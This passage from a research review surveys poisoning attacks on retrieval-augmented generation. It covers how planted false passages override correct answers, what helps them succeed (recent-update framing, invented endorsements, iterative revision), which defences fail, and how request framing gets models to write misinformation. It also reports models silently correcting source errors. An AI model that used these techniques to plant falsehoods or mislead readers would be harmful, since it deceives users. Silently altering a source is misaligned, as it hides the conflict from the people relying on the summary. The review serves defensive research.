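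Another defence flagged passages with high perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text and tends to be high for garbled writing. GPT-4 had written the false claims in fluent English, so a threshold strict enough to catch most of the poisoned passages also flagged a large share of the genuine ones. The white-box passages were slightly easier to detect because tuning them for the retriever had made them less natural.

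The researchers also deleted exact duplicates, which changed nothing because GPT-4 had worded each passage differently.

The last defence was to retrieve more passages. Five planted passages can fill a context of five, but only a tenth of a context of 50. This defence helped the most, but the attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions with 50 passages. Longer contexts also take more compute to process, and an attacker can respond by planting more passages.

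Three of the four defences analyse the wording of the question or the text, and the fourth relies on genuine passages outnumbering false ones. None checks whether a claim is true. Later defences, covered in a subsequent section, rely more on the model's own knowledge.

### Contexts with nothing but false passages

The main weakness of the original experiment is that it planted as many passages as the system retrieved. Planted passages made up 96% of those retrieved on Natural Questions, 100% on HotpotQA and 89% on MS-MARCO. The model typically received four or five passages that gave the same wrong answer and at most one genuine passage. A success rate above 90% in these conditions shows that models repeat a false answer when the passages agree on it, but not which source they would follow if the passages disagreed.

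Zou and colleagues tested this too, by fixing how many of the five passages were poisoned. The black-box success rates rose steadily:

| Poisoned passages out of five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

When one false passage appeared with four genuine ones, the system still gave the false answer about half the time. "Genuine" here means only that the attacker didn't write the passage. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined 50 Natural Questions items without any attack and found that most had fewer than three passages supporting the right answer among the top five. In many cases, the false passage may have appeared with only one passage supporting the right answer, or none,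 and several that didn't address the question.

Adding passages with the correct answer weakens the attack. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran 13 attacks on standard collections and on versions with extra texts that contained the correct answers. With the extra texts, the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG fell from 62% to 11% on Natural Questions and from 81% to 20% on HotpotQA.

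Poisoned passages still made up about half of these expanded contexts. In the original experiment, two poisoned passages out of five produced a success rate of 64–76%. The comparison is loose, since a language model judged the answers in this benchmark and the success rate on Natural Questions was lower even before the expansion. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the number of false passages matters less than whether any of the others contain the correct answer.

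How realistic the test is therefore depends on the question. Many web pages name the head of OpenAI, and a good retriever would find several of them. For a question about a small company or a rare drug interaction, there may be only one accurate page, or none. An attacker who can choose the question would do best with an obscure one, which the model is also least likely to answer correctly without retrieval.

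The test collections are also unrealistic because their texts are often too short to be split, whereas operators usually split long documents into chunks before storing them. *Confundo* (2026) reports that earlier attacks work well only when texts are not split. Splitting is probably a bigger obstacle for someone who hides a false paragraph in a long article than for someone who publishes a short page of their own.

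### One poisoned passage

Later researchers asked how much an attacker could achieve with a single passage, which is easier to plant and harder to notice. The simplest test is to run PoisonedRAG with one passage instead of five. Zhang, Chen and colleagues did so with four OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024. The attack succeeded on 52–69% of Natural Questions items, 60–83% of HotpotQA items and 55–69% of MS-MARCO items. Adding correct texts to the context cut the rate for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions from 69% to 14%. (The paper's prose gives 1%, which doesn't match its own results.)

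The paper's own single-passage attack, which presents the false claim more persuasively, succeeded 84–98% of the time. The added texts also weakened it much less, lowering its success rate only from 95–97% to about 80%. Correct documents therefore protect well against a bare assertion but less well against a passage written with them in mind.

*One Shot Dominance* (2025) found much the same on 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer correctly without documents. The experiment mixed correct documents with copies in which a wrong answer replaced the right one. GPT-4o gave the wrong answer 17.9% of the time when half the documents were correct, and 2.5% when three-quarters were. Adding invented endorsements from authoritative institutions to the false documents raised those figures to 55.5% and 46.1%. The model's knowledge of the subject presumably hadn't changed, so the endorsements were enough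 to undo most of the protection it gave.

Newer models have not removed the problem. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, tested eight models with one poisoned passage in a collection and five passages in the context. They used only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack, so every success replaced a right answer. The table averages their results over the three question sets. The first column is for PoisonedRAG, which simply asserts the false answer, and the second is for whichever of four kinds of false passage worked best on that model:

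| Reader model | PoisonedRAG | Most successful kind |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 90% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 53% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 85% |
| GPT-5-mini | 47% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43% | 52% |

Stronger models resisted the attacks better on average, but GPT-5.2 was more vulnerable than the older GPT-4o to the attacks in both columns. Passages that presented the false answer as a recent update misled GPT-5.5 most often, about twice as often as passages that simply asserted it. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that such claims are harder to reject from memory, because a model may have learned what used to be true but not whether it has changed.

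These figures are best read as upper limits, because the automatic scoring again counts a response as a success even when it mentions the planted answer only to correct it. The overcount could be larger than in the original study if newer models more often explain why they reject a passage.

A single passage also usually seems to be enough when an attacker plants several. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) examined 100 Natural Questions items with five poisoned passages each. The attack changed 90 of the answers to the attacker's choice, and 87 of those changed back when the researchers removed all five passages. They then kept one poisoned passage at a time and found that the attack rarely depended on several acting together.

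This may seem to contradict the original finding that one passage succeeds only about half the time. But the attacker needs just one of the five to be persuasive. If each had an independent 48% chance of working alone, the chance that at least one would work is

1 − (1 − 0.48)⁵ ≈ 0.96

A model that firmly knows the answer to a question may reject every planted passage about it, so the passages are unlikely to be fully independent and the real figure is probably lower. Even so, much of the benefit of planting five passages may come from having five chances to include a convincing one.

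## What the model does when a document contradicts what it knows

A knowledge conflict arises when a retrieved text contradicts the model's pretrained knowledge. For example, a passage may name Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI when the model would have answered Sam Altman. PoisonedRAG shows that models often repeat the claim in such a passage, but it doesn't separate questions the model could have answered alone from those it couldn't. Studies that first test what the model answers without the document suggest that its final answer depends largely on how confident it is in the original one and how believable the document looks.

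### Confidence and plausibility

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) was an early test of this idea. The researchers had GPT-4o write 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each based on a document that contained the answer. Six models answered the questions without the document and then with it. The researchers also changed the answer in the document, by amounts from slight to absurd, and asked again.

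In one example, GPT-4o put the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation at 20 mg, while the reference answer was 30 mg. It adopted the document's figure when the document gave 30 or 45 mg, but kept its answer of 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg.

The table shows how often each model followed the document when only one side was right:

| Model | Only the model was right | Only the document was right |
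|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus (2024) | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet (2024) | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 86% |
| Llama-3 | 53% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% |

A model that always followed the document would score 100% in both columns, so the difference between the two shows how well a model distinguished good documents from bad ones. The difference was 59 points for Claude Opus and about 21 for GPT-3.5.

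The models adopted the document's answer less often the further it was from their own. They also kept their own answers more often when they were more confident in them. Wu and colleagues measured this confidence by the probability the model had assigned to the words of its answer.

### When following the document is reasonable

A model can reasonably give up a correct answer when a document contradicts it, because documents are often right and the model can't be certain which of its own answers are mistakes. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) argues that a system should keep both its own answer and the document's, and weigh them using an explicit prior, a probability for how far it trusts documents in general.

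Bayes' rule shows how such a prior would work in a simple case. Let p be the probability the model gives its own answer before reading, and q the probability it gives the document's answer. Let r be the chance that a document is right, and w the chance that a wrong document would contain this particular wrong answer. After reading, the odds of the model's answer against the document's are

p × (1 − r) × w  to  q × r

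Suppose the model assigns a probability of 90% to its own answer and 1% to the document's. If 95% of documents are right and w is 0.1, the two sides are 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0045 for the model's answer and 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095 for the document's. The document's answer is about twice as likely, so the model should follow the document.

If the document's answer had initially seemed a hundred times less likely, the odds would be about 47 to 1 in favour of the model's own answer. This matches the patterns in *ClashEval*, since a model should resist the document more when it is surer of its own answer and when the alternative is more far-fetched.

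The right choice also depends on the share of documents that are false. In the first example, if only half the documents were right, the odds would be 9 to 1 in favour of the model's own answer. A model usually can't observe this share. Experiments in which every contradicting document is false therefore make trusting documents look worse than it would be in ordinary use.

### Testing the model without documents first

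To show that a document overrode what a model knew, a study must first establish that the model knew it. Showing the model the document and then asking what it would have answered from memory isn't enough, because the document may already have influenced that answer. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) does this but acknowledges that the result is not a true document-free answer.

Recent models nearly always adopt a document's answer when given a single document that contradicts what they know. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), GPT-5.5 did so 98.4% of the time, a Claude model 99.1% and a Gemini model 97.6%. The rates in *ClashEval* were much lower, but it deliberately included absurd answers, so the difference doesn't show that newer models more readily accept what a document says.

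A model may be much less likely to follow a passage that contradicts what it knows if it reads other passages too. GPT-5.5 followed the contradicting passage less often in Zhurekbay and colleagues' tests, where it read five passages and at most one was poisoned.

Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, varied the mixture directly. The study used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Without documents, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and Llama-3.1-8B answered 49. Both models then answered again with three passages, and an instruction to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted. The override rate is the share of questions the model had answered correctly alone but failed to answer correctly with the passages:

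| False passages out of three | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| 1 | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| 3 | 56.8% | 56.3% |

As expected, false passages led models to change correct answers to wrong ones. For instance, one model correctly put the number of neurons in the human brain at about 86 billion, then changed its answer to 97 billion. Surprisingly, both models also lost around 40% of their correct answers when none of the passages was deliberately false.

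Yigit-Sert suggests that these "clean" passages were not very good. A search program picked them from Wikipedia and nobody checked them by hand, so some may have been incomplete or irrelevant.

The scoring may also be partly responsible. A reply counted as an override whenever it failed to state the right fact, which would include a reply saying that the passages didn't contain the answer. The confidence ratings suggest that many overrides with clean passages were of this kind. Yigit-Sert rated each wrong reply from 0 for hedged to 2 for definite. GPT-4o's wrong replies scored 1.607 points higher on average with three false passages than with three clean ones. Since the scale stops at 2, the average with clean passages was at most 0.393.

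This limits how many of the wrong replies can have been hedged. With clean passages, GPT-4o gave 28 wrong replies, at least 17 of them hedged. With three false passages, it gave 42, at most eight of them hedged. Unhedged wrong replies therefore rose from at most 11 to at least 34, a much larger change than the override rates suggest. The false passages made GPT-4o confidently wrong, while the clean passages seem mostly to have made it vague, much as irrelevant documents made Qwen2.5-7B decline in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

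The study is small. It used one answer per question to decide what each model knew, so lucky guesses probably raised the override rate in every row.

### Recognising a falsehood and resisting it

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, compared known and unknown facts on a much larger scale. They used a language model to write more than ten million passages, most of them false, about facts drawn largely from the database Wikidata. They first asked each model a multiple-choice question about a fact, without documents, to see whether it knew the answer. They then showed it a false passage and asked whether the passage was misinformation. These are the shares of false passages that some of the models identified, for the simplest kind of factual error:

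| Model | Model knew the fact | Model did not know the fact |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.4% | 88.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 75.1% | 64.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.2% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.2% | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 34.6% | 26.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 19.2% | 16.9% |

All twelve models in the study did better on facts they knew, but only by 2 to 13 points. The differences between models were far larger. GPT-4o identified 88% of the false passages about facts it didn't know, while Llama-3-8B identified only 19% of the false passages about facts it knew.

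Peng and colleagues suggest that models can spot falsehoods from inconsistencies in the text even without knowing the fact. That is plausible, but these success rates were measured only on false passages, so a model that tends to call any passage misinformation would also score well. That tendency might explain why Qwen2.5-3B identified 73% of the false passages about facts it knew, while the larger Qwen2.5-7B identified only 14%. Comparing known and unknown facts within one model largely avoids this problem, although lucky guesses still make the comparison less accurate.

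The researchers also gave models a single false passage and repeated a question the models had previously answered correctly. The models kept their original answers less than 20% of the time. Some passages described a different person or thing with the same name, so following them was not always clearly wrong, but models also accepted plain factual errors.

Models did better when they had a passage containing the correct answer along with the false one. They generally favoured the correct passage, and larger models did so more strongly. A model's knowledge may therefore be more useful for choosing between two documents than for rejecting the only one it has.

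A model may have enough knowledge to identify a falsehood when asked whether a passage is misinformation, and still repeat it when answering an ordinary question. Unlike the misinformation question, an ordinary question doesn't direct the model to check the passage, and the usual instruction to answer from the documents discourages checking.

### Attacks on known and unknown claims

In *ADMIT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how the success of a poisoning attack varied with the model's initial judgements. They attacked a fact-checking system, which reads a claim and some retrieved passages and returns a verdict of "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". They planted passages written to be persuasive alongside genuine evidence, and the attack succeeded if these passages led the system to the attacker's chosen verdict.

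The researchers took claims from FEVER, a collection of general-knowledge claims, and recorded GPT-4o's verdicts without documents and with genuine passages. They then attacked the system with five planted passages per claim while it retrieved ten passages in total, so at least half of the context was still genuine:

| GPT-4o's verdicts before the attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Both verdicts matched the truth | 52% |
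| One was "supported" and the other "refuted" | 75% |
| Both were "not enough information" | 98% |

The order fits the idea that a model with a firm answer is harder to mislead. However, *ADMIT* warns that the results show an association, not a causal effect of pretrained knowledge, because the researchers grouped existing claims instead of changing what the model knew.

The groups differed in other ways that could explain much of the result. In the first group, the genuine passages led GPT-4o to the right verdict, so the planted passages had to outweigh good evidence. In the last group, GPT-4o couldn't reach a verdict even with the genuine passages, so the planted ones probably had little evidence to outweigh. The attacker's task was also easier in that group, because GPT-4o could move from "not enough information" to a verdict without reversing an earlier one.

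*ADMIT*'s main set of claims allows a somewhat fairer comparison, because the genuine evidence was good enough for a correct verdict in both sets. GPT-4o judged all of the main set's claims correctly with genuine passages, whether or not it could do so without them, and the attack succeeded on 63%. The success rate was 11 points lower for the claims that GPT-4o also judged correctly without documents. *ADMIT* sampled the two sets separately, so this difference still does not isolate the effect of the model's own knowledge.

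The attack succeeded about half the time even when the model's knowledge and genuine evidence both supported the truth. One reason may be that a passage can mislead without contradicting the model's knowledge. In one example, the false claim was that Amsterdam is not the capital of the Netherlands. GPT-4o rejected passages that flatly denied that it is, but accepted one that called Amsterdam the constitutional capital and The Hague, where the government sits, the capital in practice.

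The attack doesn't always work this way. When a planted passage cited a leaked report claiming that the sea level around Tuvalu was stable, Llama-3.3-70B accepted the claim. GPT-4o and o1-mini mentioned the report but followed the genuine evidence that the sea was rising.

### Better evidence for the same false claim

Knowledge and evidence varied together in *ADMIT*'s comparison, so cause and effect are unclear. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by keeping the false claims the same and changing only the evidence for them.

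GPT-4.1 turned news articles into 4,800 false claims at three levels of difficulty. Easy claims contained obvious errors, while hard ones stayed close to the article and distorted a detail. GPT-4.1 also wrote three pieces of false evidence for each claim, then repeatedly criticised and revised them to make them more credible. One claim was that a solar eclipse would disrupt mobile phones. The first piece of evidence for it began as a casual comment from someone who expected to be offline. After three rounds of revision, it had become a report of interviews with astronomers on Chile's national television channel.

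Models rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or below counted as correct. These are GPT-5's accuracy rates:

| Evidence for the false claim | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 97.5% | 95.3% |
| Before revision | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| After one round | 76.6% | 50.9% | 38.8% |
| After three rounds | 63.0% | 35.9% | 25.6% |

The unrevised evidence made GPT-5 slightly more accurate, perhaps because weak support makes a doubtful claim look more doubtful. Three rounds of revision reduced its accuracy on hard claims from 95.3% to 25.6%. GPT-5's pretrained knowledge stayed the same, so the evidence must have caused the drop.

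It is less certain that GPT-5 knew the claims were false to begin with. All of them were false, so a model that doubted any unsupported claim would score well in the first row without knowing anything about the news story. GPT-5 may have rejected many of the hard claims only because they were unsupported. If so, it was reasonable for it to change its mind when shown apparently credible evidence, even though that evidence was false. The easy claims are a better test of knowledge because they were more likely to contradict things GPT-5 had learned. It still rejected 63% of those after three rounds, so its knowledge probably helped it somewhat to resist the false evidence.

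Wan and colleagues also tested real misinformation from 16 existing datasets, adding invented evidence to 250 false items. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 57.2% after three rounds. The effect therefore also occurs with claims that GPT-4.1 did not invent, although GPT-4.1 still wrote the evidence.

Reasoning before answering made one model easier to mislead. After three rounds, Qwen-turbo correctly rejected 29% of hard claims with reasoning switched on and 55% with it off. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models give more weight to whether evidence is coherent than to whether it is true. Calderon and colleagues, by contrast, found that thinking helps models recall facts they can't otherwise produce. Better recall may not help if the model uses its reasoning to build on the document instead of checking it.

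The researchers then tested whether the false evidence affected practical advice, using 800 questions such as whether to get vaccinated. GPT-5's advice changed in 29% of cases, sometimes from waiting for confirmation to acting at once. They built the questions only from claims on which the evidence had already misled GPT-5, so this is not a general rate. The advice stayed much the same in the other 71%, so a change in a model's stated belief doesn't always change what it recommends.

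### When a model silently corrects its source

A model that holds to its own knowledge can also cause problems. Suppose a teacher asks for a summary of a student's essay that describes Confucius as an American philosopher of the Civil War period. If the summary calls him a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period, it is factually right but hides the student's mistake.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*, measured how often models silently correct errors in a source text. They took 1,000 Wikipedia texts, replaced names of people, places and other things with wrong ones, and had models summarise or rephrase the altered texts. They counted a silent correction when the output contained the original name but not the replacement.

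In one version of the test, the replacement was a word whose vector lay close to that of the original name. GPT-4o's summaries silently corrected 5.35% of these changes. This sounds rare, but summaries leave out most of the details in a text, and in 83% of cases GPT-4o's summary contained neither name. The last column of the table counts only cases in which at least one of the two names appeared, using the study's published figures:

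| Model | Silent corrections, all changed names | Silent corrections, names that appeared |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.65% | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.88% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 5.35% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.78% | 20% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.81% | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.88% | 6% |

Larger models generally made more silent corrections than smaller ones from the same developer. Li and colleagues attribute this to the larger models' greater knowledge, but they didn't test which facts each model knew, and a model could have worked out some of the original names from the rest of the text. The correction rate also depended on how the researchers chose replacements. When GPT-4o picked plausible substitutes of the same type, such as one person for another, its summaries silently corrected only about 10% of the names that appeared.

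Li and colleagues also found many more silent corrections near the start of a text. GPT-4o corrected 11.81% of changed names in the first quarter and 0.97% in the last. Much of this difference arises because summaries mention more of the early names. Among names that appeared in the summary, the rates were 41% and 21%.

An open correction would serve the teacher better than a faithful summary or a silent correction, because it would report both what the student claimed and that the claim is wrong. It would normally have to contain both names. GPT-4o's summaries contained both in only 0.65% of cases, about an eighth as often as they silently restored the original. Some of those summaries confused the two names or treated them as separate people or things, so they weren't corrections.

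A short instruction to use only the given text roughly halved the rate of silent corrections for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The instruction couldn't have changed what the models knew, so it must have changed how they used that knowledge.

Models silently correct some errors but readily accept false documents elsewhere, probably partly because the documents differ. Li and colleagues changed names but left the rest of each article in place, so the surrounding details often still pointed to the original name. A poisoned passage, by contrast, usually supports its false claim throughout.

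### What knowledge protects against

Pretrained knowledge gives a model some protection against obviously implausible answers and helps it choose the correct document when one is available. It gives much less protection when the only relevant document contains a plausible falsehood, especially one that seems to have credible support.

Knowledge also appears to have a smaller effect than evidence. Knowing a fact raised detection by 2 to 13 points in Peng and colleagues' simplest test, while three rounds of revision to the evidence lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 37 to 70 points. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that knowing the right answer does not reliably lead a model to reject a wrong one.

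A model that knows the correct answer may also fail to tell the user that the document contradicts it. Whether the model repeats the document's false claim or silently corrects it, the answer is fluent and gives no sign of the conflict.

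## How often models refuse to write a false passage

In VEX-Bench, Huang and colleagues found that a misleading article cost 0.1 to 4.3 US cents to generate with a language model, while checking one with an AI agent cost 15 to 22 cents. If models refused to write such articles, fewer would reach the collections that RAG systems search. How often models refuse depends heavily on how someone asks.

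### The same topics, requested in different ways

Huang and colleagues tested seven models on 60 topics, ten each in health, politics, public safety, finance, identity groups and the environment. They drew the topics from recent news but removed the names of people, institutions and countries. Each model had two tasks, inventing misleading articles and rewriting true ones. The researchers made each request in seven ways, most of them adapted from earlier studies, for a total of 5,880 requests.

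The direct version openly asked for a misleading article that would spread widely. Another version, adapted from PoisonedRAG, asked for a dry reference text with a false claim in it. These are the shares of requests that each model did not refuse:

| Model | Direct: invent | Direct: rewrite | PoisonedRAG version: invent | PoisonedRAG version: rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.7% | 81.7% |
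| GPT-5.4 | 63.3% | 18.3% | 78.3% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.7% | 20.0% | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 3.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 23.3% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 61.7% | 6.7% | 100.0% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.3% | 26.7% | 98.3% | 88.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.0% | 28.3% | 26.7% | 88.3% |
| **Average** | **31.9%** | **15.0%** | **69.5%** | **75.5%** |

Both versions made clear that the text should mislead, so a model could have refused either for that reason. They differed mainly in the stated purpose and the kind of text requested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all 120 direct requests but only 19 of the 120 in the PoisonedRAG version. Qwen3.5-Flash refused nearly all requests to invent an article in both versions. The most effective of the seven approaches got models to comply with 99.5% of requests to invent an article and 98.1% of requests to rewrite one.

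The VEX-Bench version of PoisonedRAG tests only the writing of the passage, with no retriever and no second model to read the result. The original attack supplied a wrong answer, which the model writing the passage might recognise as false. VEX-Bench instead supplies a topic, such as a resurgence of measles, and the model has to make up a false claim about it. A refusal therefore can't show that the model recognised a false claim.

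The results also varied by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote misleading articles much less often in health, politics, public safety and identity groups than in finance and the environment. GPT-5.4 varied less, and Grok-4.1-Fast complied with most requests in every domain. Law was not one of the six domains, though some topics concerned court cases.

### What counts as a refusal

One of the seven approaches happens to test the scoring. Its prompt for the invention task requested an ordinary informative article and didn't mention misleading anyone. The models returned a complete article in the required format 99.3% of the time, yet the scoring counted 29.8% of the replies as refusals. By this scoring, five of the seven models refused the ordinary request more often than the PoisonedRAG version. Grok-4.1-Fast's scored refusal rate was 28.3% for the ordinary request and zero for the PoisonedRAG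 version.

Huang and colleagues don't explain how they detected refusals. A scorer looking for misinformation might have counted an accurate article as a refusal. Some models may also have written that they had no information about such recent events, which is abstention rather than refusal. Neither problem plausibly explains the change in Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour between the direct and PoisonedRAG versions, but smaller differences between models may mean little.

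The scoring can also err the other way, by counting a harmless reply as compliance. GPT-5.4 did not refuse 38 of the 60 direct requests to invent a misleading article, but a fact-checking agent found support for 92.5% of the claims in the resulting articles, compared with 14.0% for Grok-4.1-Fast's. GPT-5.4's articles for the honest request scored 88.1%. The model seems to have avoided the misinformation by writing mostly accurate text, without openly refusing. For the PoisonedRAG version, the agent found support for only 9.5% of the articles' claims across all models.

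The refusal counts may also include technical failures. Models had to return their articles in JSON, and a refusal in ordinary prose breaks that format, as does an article cut off halfway. In each of the 98 combinations of model, task and approach, the number of replies counted as non-refusals was no higher than the number in valid JSON. This suggests that the researchers counted every reply with invalid JSON as a refusal.

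A reply in valid JSON can also be a refusal. With one persuasive way of asking, GPT-5.4 returned valid JSON for all 60 invention requests, but 52 of the replies were scored as refusals, all of which a program that checked only the format would have missed.

Some replies are hard to classify even when a scorer reads them carefully. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to biology questions, used three judges to sort replies into five classes:

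| Class | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Refused openly | 29.1% |
| Refused indirectly | 1.1% |
| Gave no meaningful response | 1.3% |
| Complied in part | 15.8% |
| Complied in full | 52.8% |

Counting only open and indirect refusals gives a refusal rate of 30.2%. Including replies with no meaningful response raises it to 31.5%, and also including partial compliance raises it to 47.3%. Two studies could therefore report very different refusal rates for the same replies.

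Searching for phrases such as "I can't help" is an easy way to count refusals, but it misses refusals worded differently and can flag compliant text that contains such a phrase, for instance in a quotation. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), which had models edit people's posts, reports that a language model detected refusals better than keyword matching did. The detecting model was instructed to count a post arguing against engaging with someone as an edit, because such a post can look like a refusal.

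### Requests that supply the false claim

In many realistic cases, the user supplies a claim and asks for a passage that supports it. Wu and colleagues tested this in *ADMIT*, their study of attacks on fact-checking systems. They asked nine models to write a passage supporting a chosen verdict on each of 800 claims, 200 from each of four collections.

Eight of the models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, refused none of the 800 requests. If the requests are representative, the true refusal rate for each of these models is very probably below 0.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, was the only one that refused any:

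| Collection | Requests Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | 7% |
| Climate | 11% |
| Science | 18% |
| Health | 23% |

Ignorance probably does not explain every case in which a model complied, because each request included passages that contradicted the position the model had to argue for. However, the request presented the work as helping a fact-checking system reach a given verdict, which may have made the task seem legitimate.

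The difference between general knowledge and health is too large to be due to chance, but the five-point difference between science and health could be. Wu and colleagues did not isolate the cause. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have been more cautious about medical claims, but the collections also differ in other ways. Many health claims are fragments of search results, with spelling mistakes or a question and its answer run together, while the other collections contain mostly well-formed sentences.

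The researchers searched for common refusal phrases and then checked the results by hand. If they checked only flagged replies, they would have missed any that corrected the claim in words the search didn't cover. The refusal counts of zero are firm evidence that models rarely gave a standard refusal, but weaker evidence that they always wrote what the researchers asked for.

Newer models rarely refused in a similar test. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how false claims spread among AI agents. One agent played a person who believed a false claim and had to write a post supporting it. The researchers repeated this with 540 claims about things they had invented.

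Claude Sonnet 5 refused to write 13 of the posts (2.4%) and Claude Opus 5 refused 3 (0.6%). The other eight models, including GPT-5.5, refused none. The researchers classed 135 of the claims as impossible. Even if all 13 of Claude Sonnet 5's refusals were for these claims, it wrote posts for the other 122. When asked for its own view, it accepted 0.2% of all the claims, so belief in the claims does not explain why it wrote the posts.

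These low rates may not apply to more consequential falsehoods. The claims covered subjects such as commerce, mathematics and the arts, but not health or law, and a false statement about an invented object would not obviously harm anyone. The writer also had an assigned role, so a model could treat the post as part of a simulation.

In another test, Yu and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, a small model that never refused, as the writer and stronger models as the other agents. By the end, an average of 30.6% of the agents running GPT-5.5 had accepted the claim. As with PoisonedRAG, an attacker could get around one model's refusal by using another model.

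### Real rumours in different countries and languages

Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, collected 440 false claims that fact-checkers had investigated in eight regions, including the United States, Nigeria, Nepal and the Arab countries. They asked models in eight languages to write an article about each claim, without telling the models that it was false. Native speakers judged whether the model had complied or refused, and agreed on 97% of an initial sample of 100 replies.

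The models refused most often when asked in English about a claim concerning the United States, but even then they usually complied. Llama-3.3-70B wrote 68% of the articles in that case and between 96% and 100% for many non-Western regions. For claims about Nigeria, it complied with 69% of requests in English, 88% in Urdu and 100% in Nepali. GPT-4o wrote 77% of the articles about Cameroon in English, 93% in French and all of them in Urdu.

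Rumours differ between countries, so these comparisons mix the effect of the country with that of the claim. To separate the two, Khan and colleagues turned the claims into templates and filled in names from 195 countries. In English, Llama-3.3-70B complied with 65.6% of requests about the United States and 83.3% of those about Eswatini. Compliance tended to be higher for countries with a lower Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of health, education and income. The correlation was modest (−0.35 in English) and not statistically significant in three of the languages.

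The researchers used the index to estimate roughly how much training text covers a country. A model might refuse fewer false claims about Eswatini because it has less information about the country or because its safety training included fewer examples from there, and the experiment can't distinguish these causes.

The larger test produced too many replies for people to read, so Llama-3.3-70B judged them. Its labels matched the human labels about 90% of the time. That many errors would make the rate for any one country unreliable, but they are less likely to explain a broad pattern across 195 countries unless the judge erred in different ways for different countries.

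### Why models usually comply

A request for a false passage often looks like an ordinary writing request. For example, a request for a short news item about Tim Cook taking over OpenAI is worded like one about a real appointment.

Other research suggests that models more readily refuse openly improper requests. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models uphold research integrity standards, refusals became less common as requests became more covert. Most of the refusals that remained also corrected the user, so a scorer looking only for bare refusals could miss some of them.

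Khan and colleagues found a similar weakness in classifiers, programs that screen requests before a model sees them. They gave one, ShieldGemma, an explicit rule against demonstrably false claims. It flagged only 6% of the English requests for misinformation, so such a rule evidently isn't enough if the classifier can't recognise falsehoods.

This explanation doesn't account for VEX-Bench's PoisonedRAG version, in which the prompt openly requested a false claim and models still wrote one most of the time. A second possibility is that safety training teaches models to refuse recognisable kinds of harm more than falsehood itself. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* found that models refused about 95% of requests involving violent crimes but only 47% of requests for specialised advice.

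Khan and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Their rates varied with the kind of person or thing that a false claim concerned. The table shows how often models wrote the article, averaged across countries:

| Target of the claim | English | French | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public figure | 40.7% | 36.9% | 82.8% |
| Political figure | 57.5% | 48.5% | 83.6% |
| Country | 77.4% | 70.3% | 90.1% |
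| City | 78.3% | 57.8% | 87.7% |
| News agency | 84.0% | 73.2% | 93.5% |
| Nationality | 85.6% | 72.6% | 88.5% |
| Religious group | 87.5% | 67.0% | 83.7% |

In English and French, models refused much more often when the claim named an individual, but in Turkish this difference largely disappeared. Defamation of a named person is a more familiar kind of harm than a false statistic about a country. Severity alone can't explain the pattern, because a lie about a religious group can also do serious damage, yet models wrote 87.5% of those articles in English. The claims also differed in other ways between categories, so naming an individual may not be the only cause.

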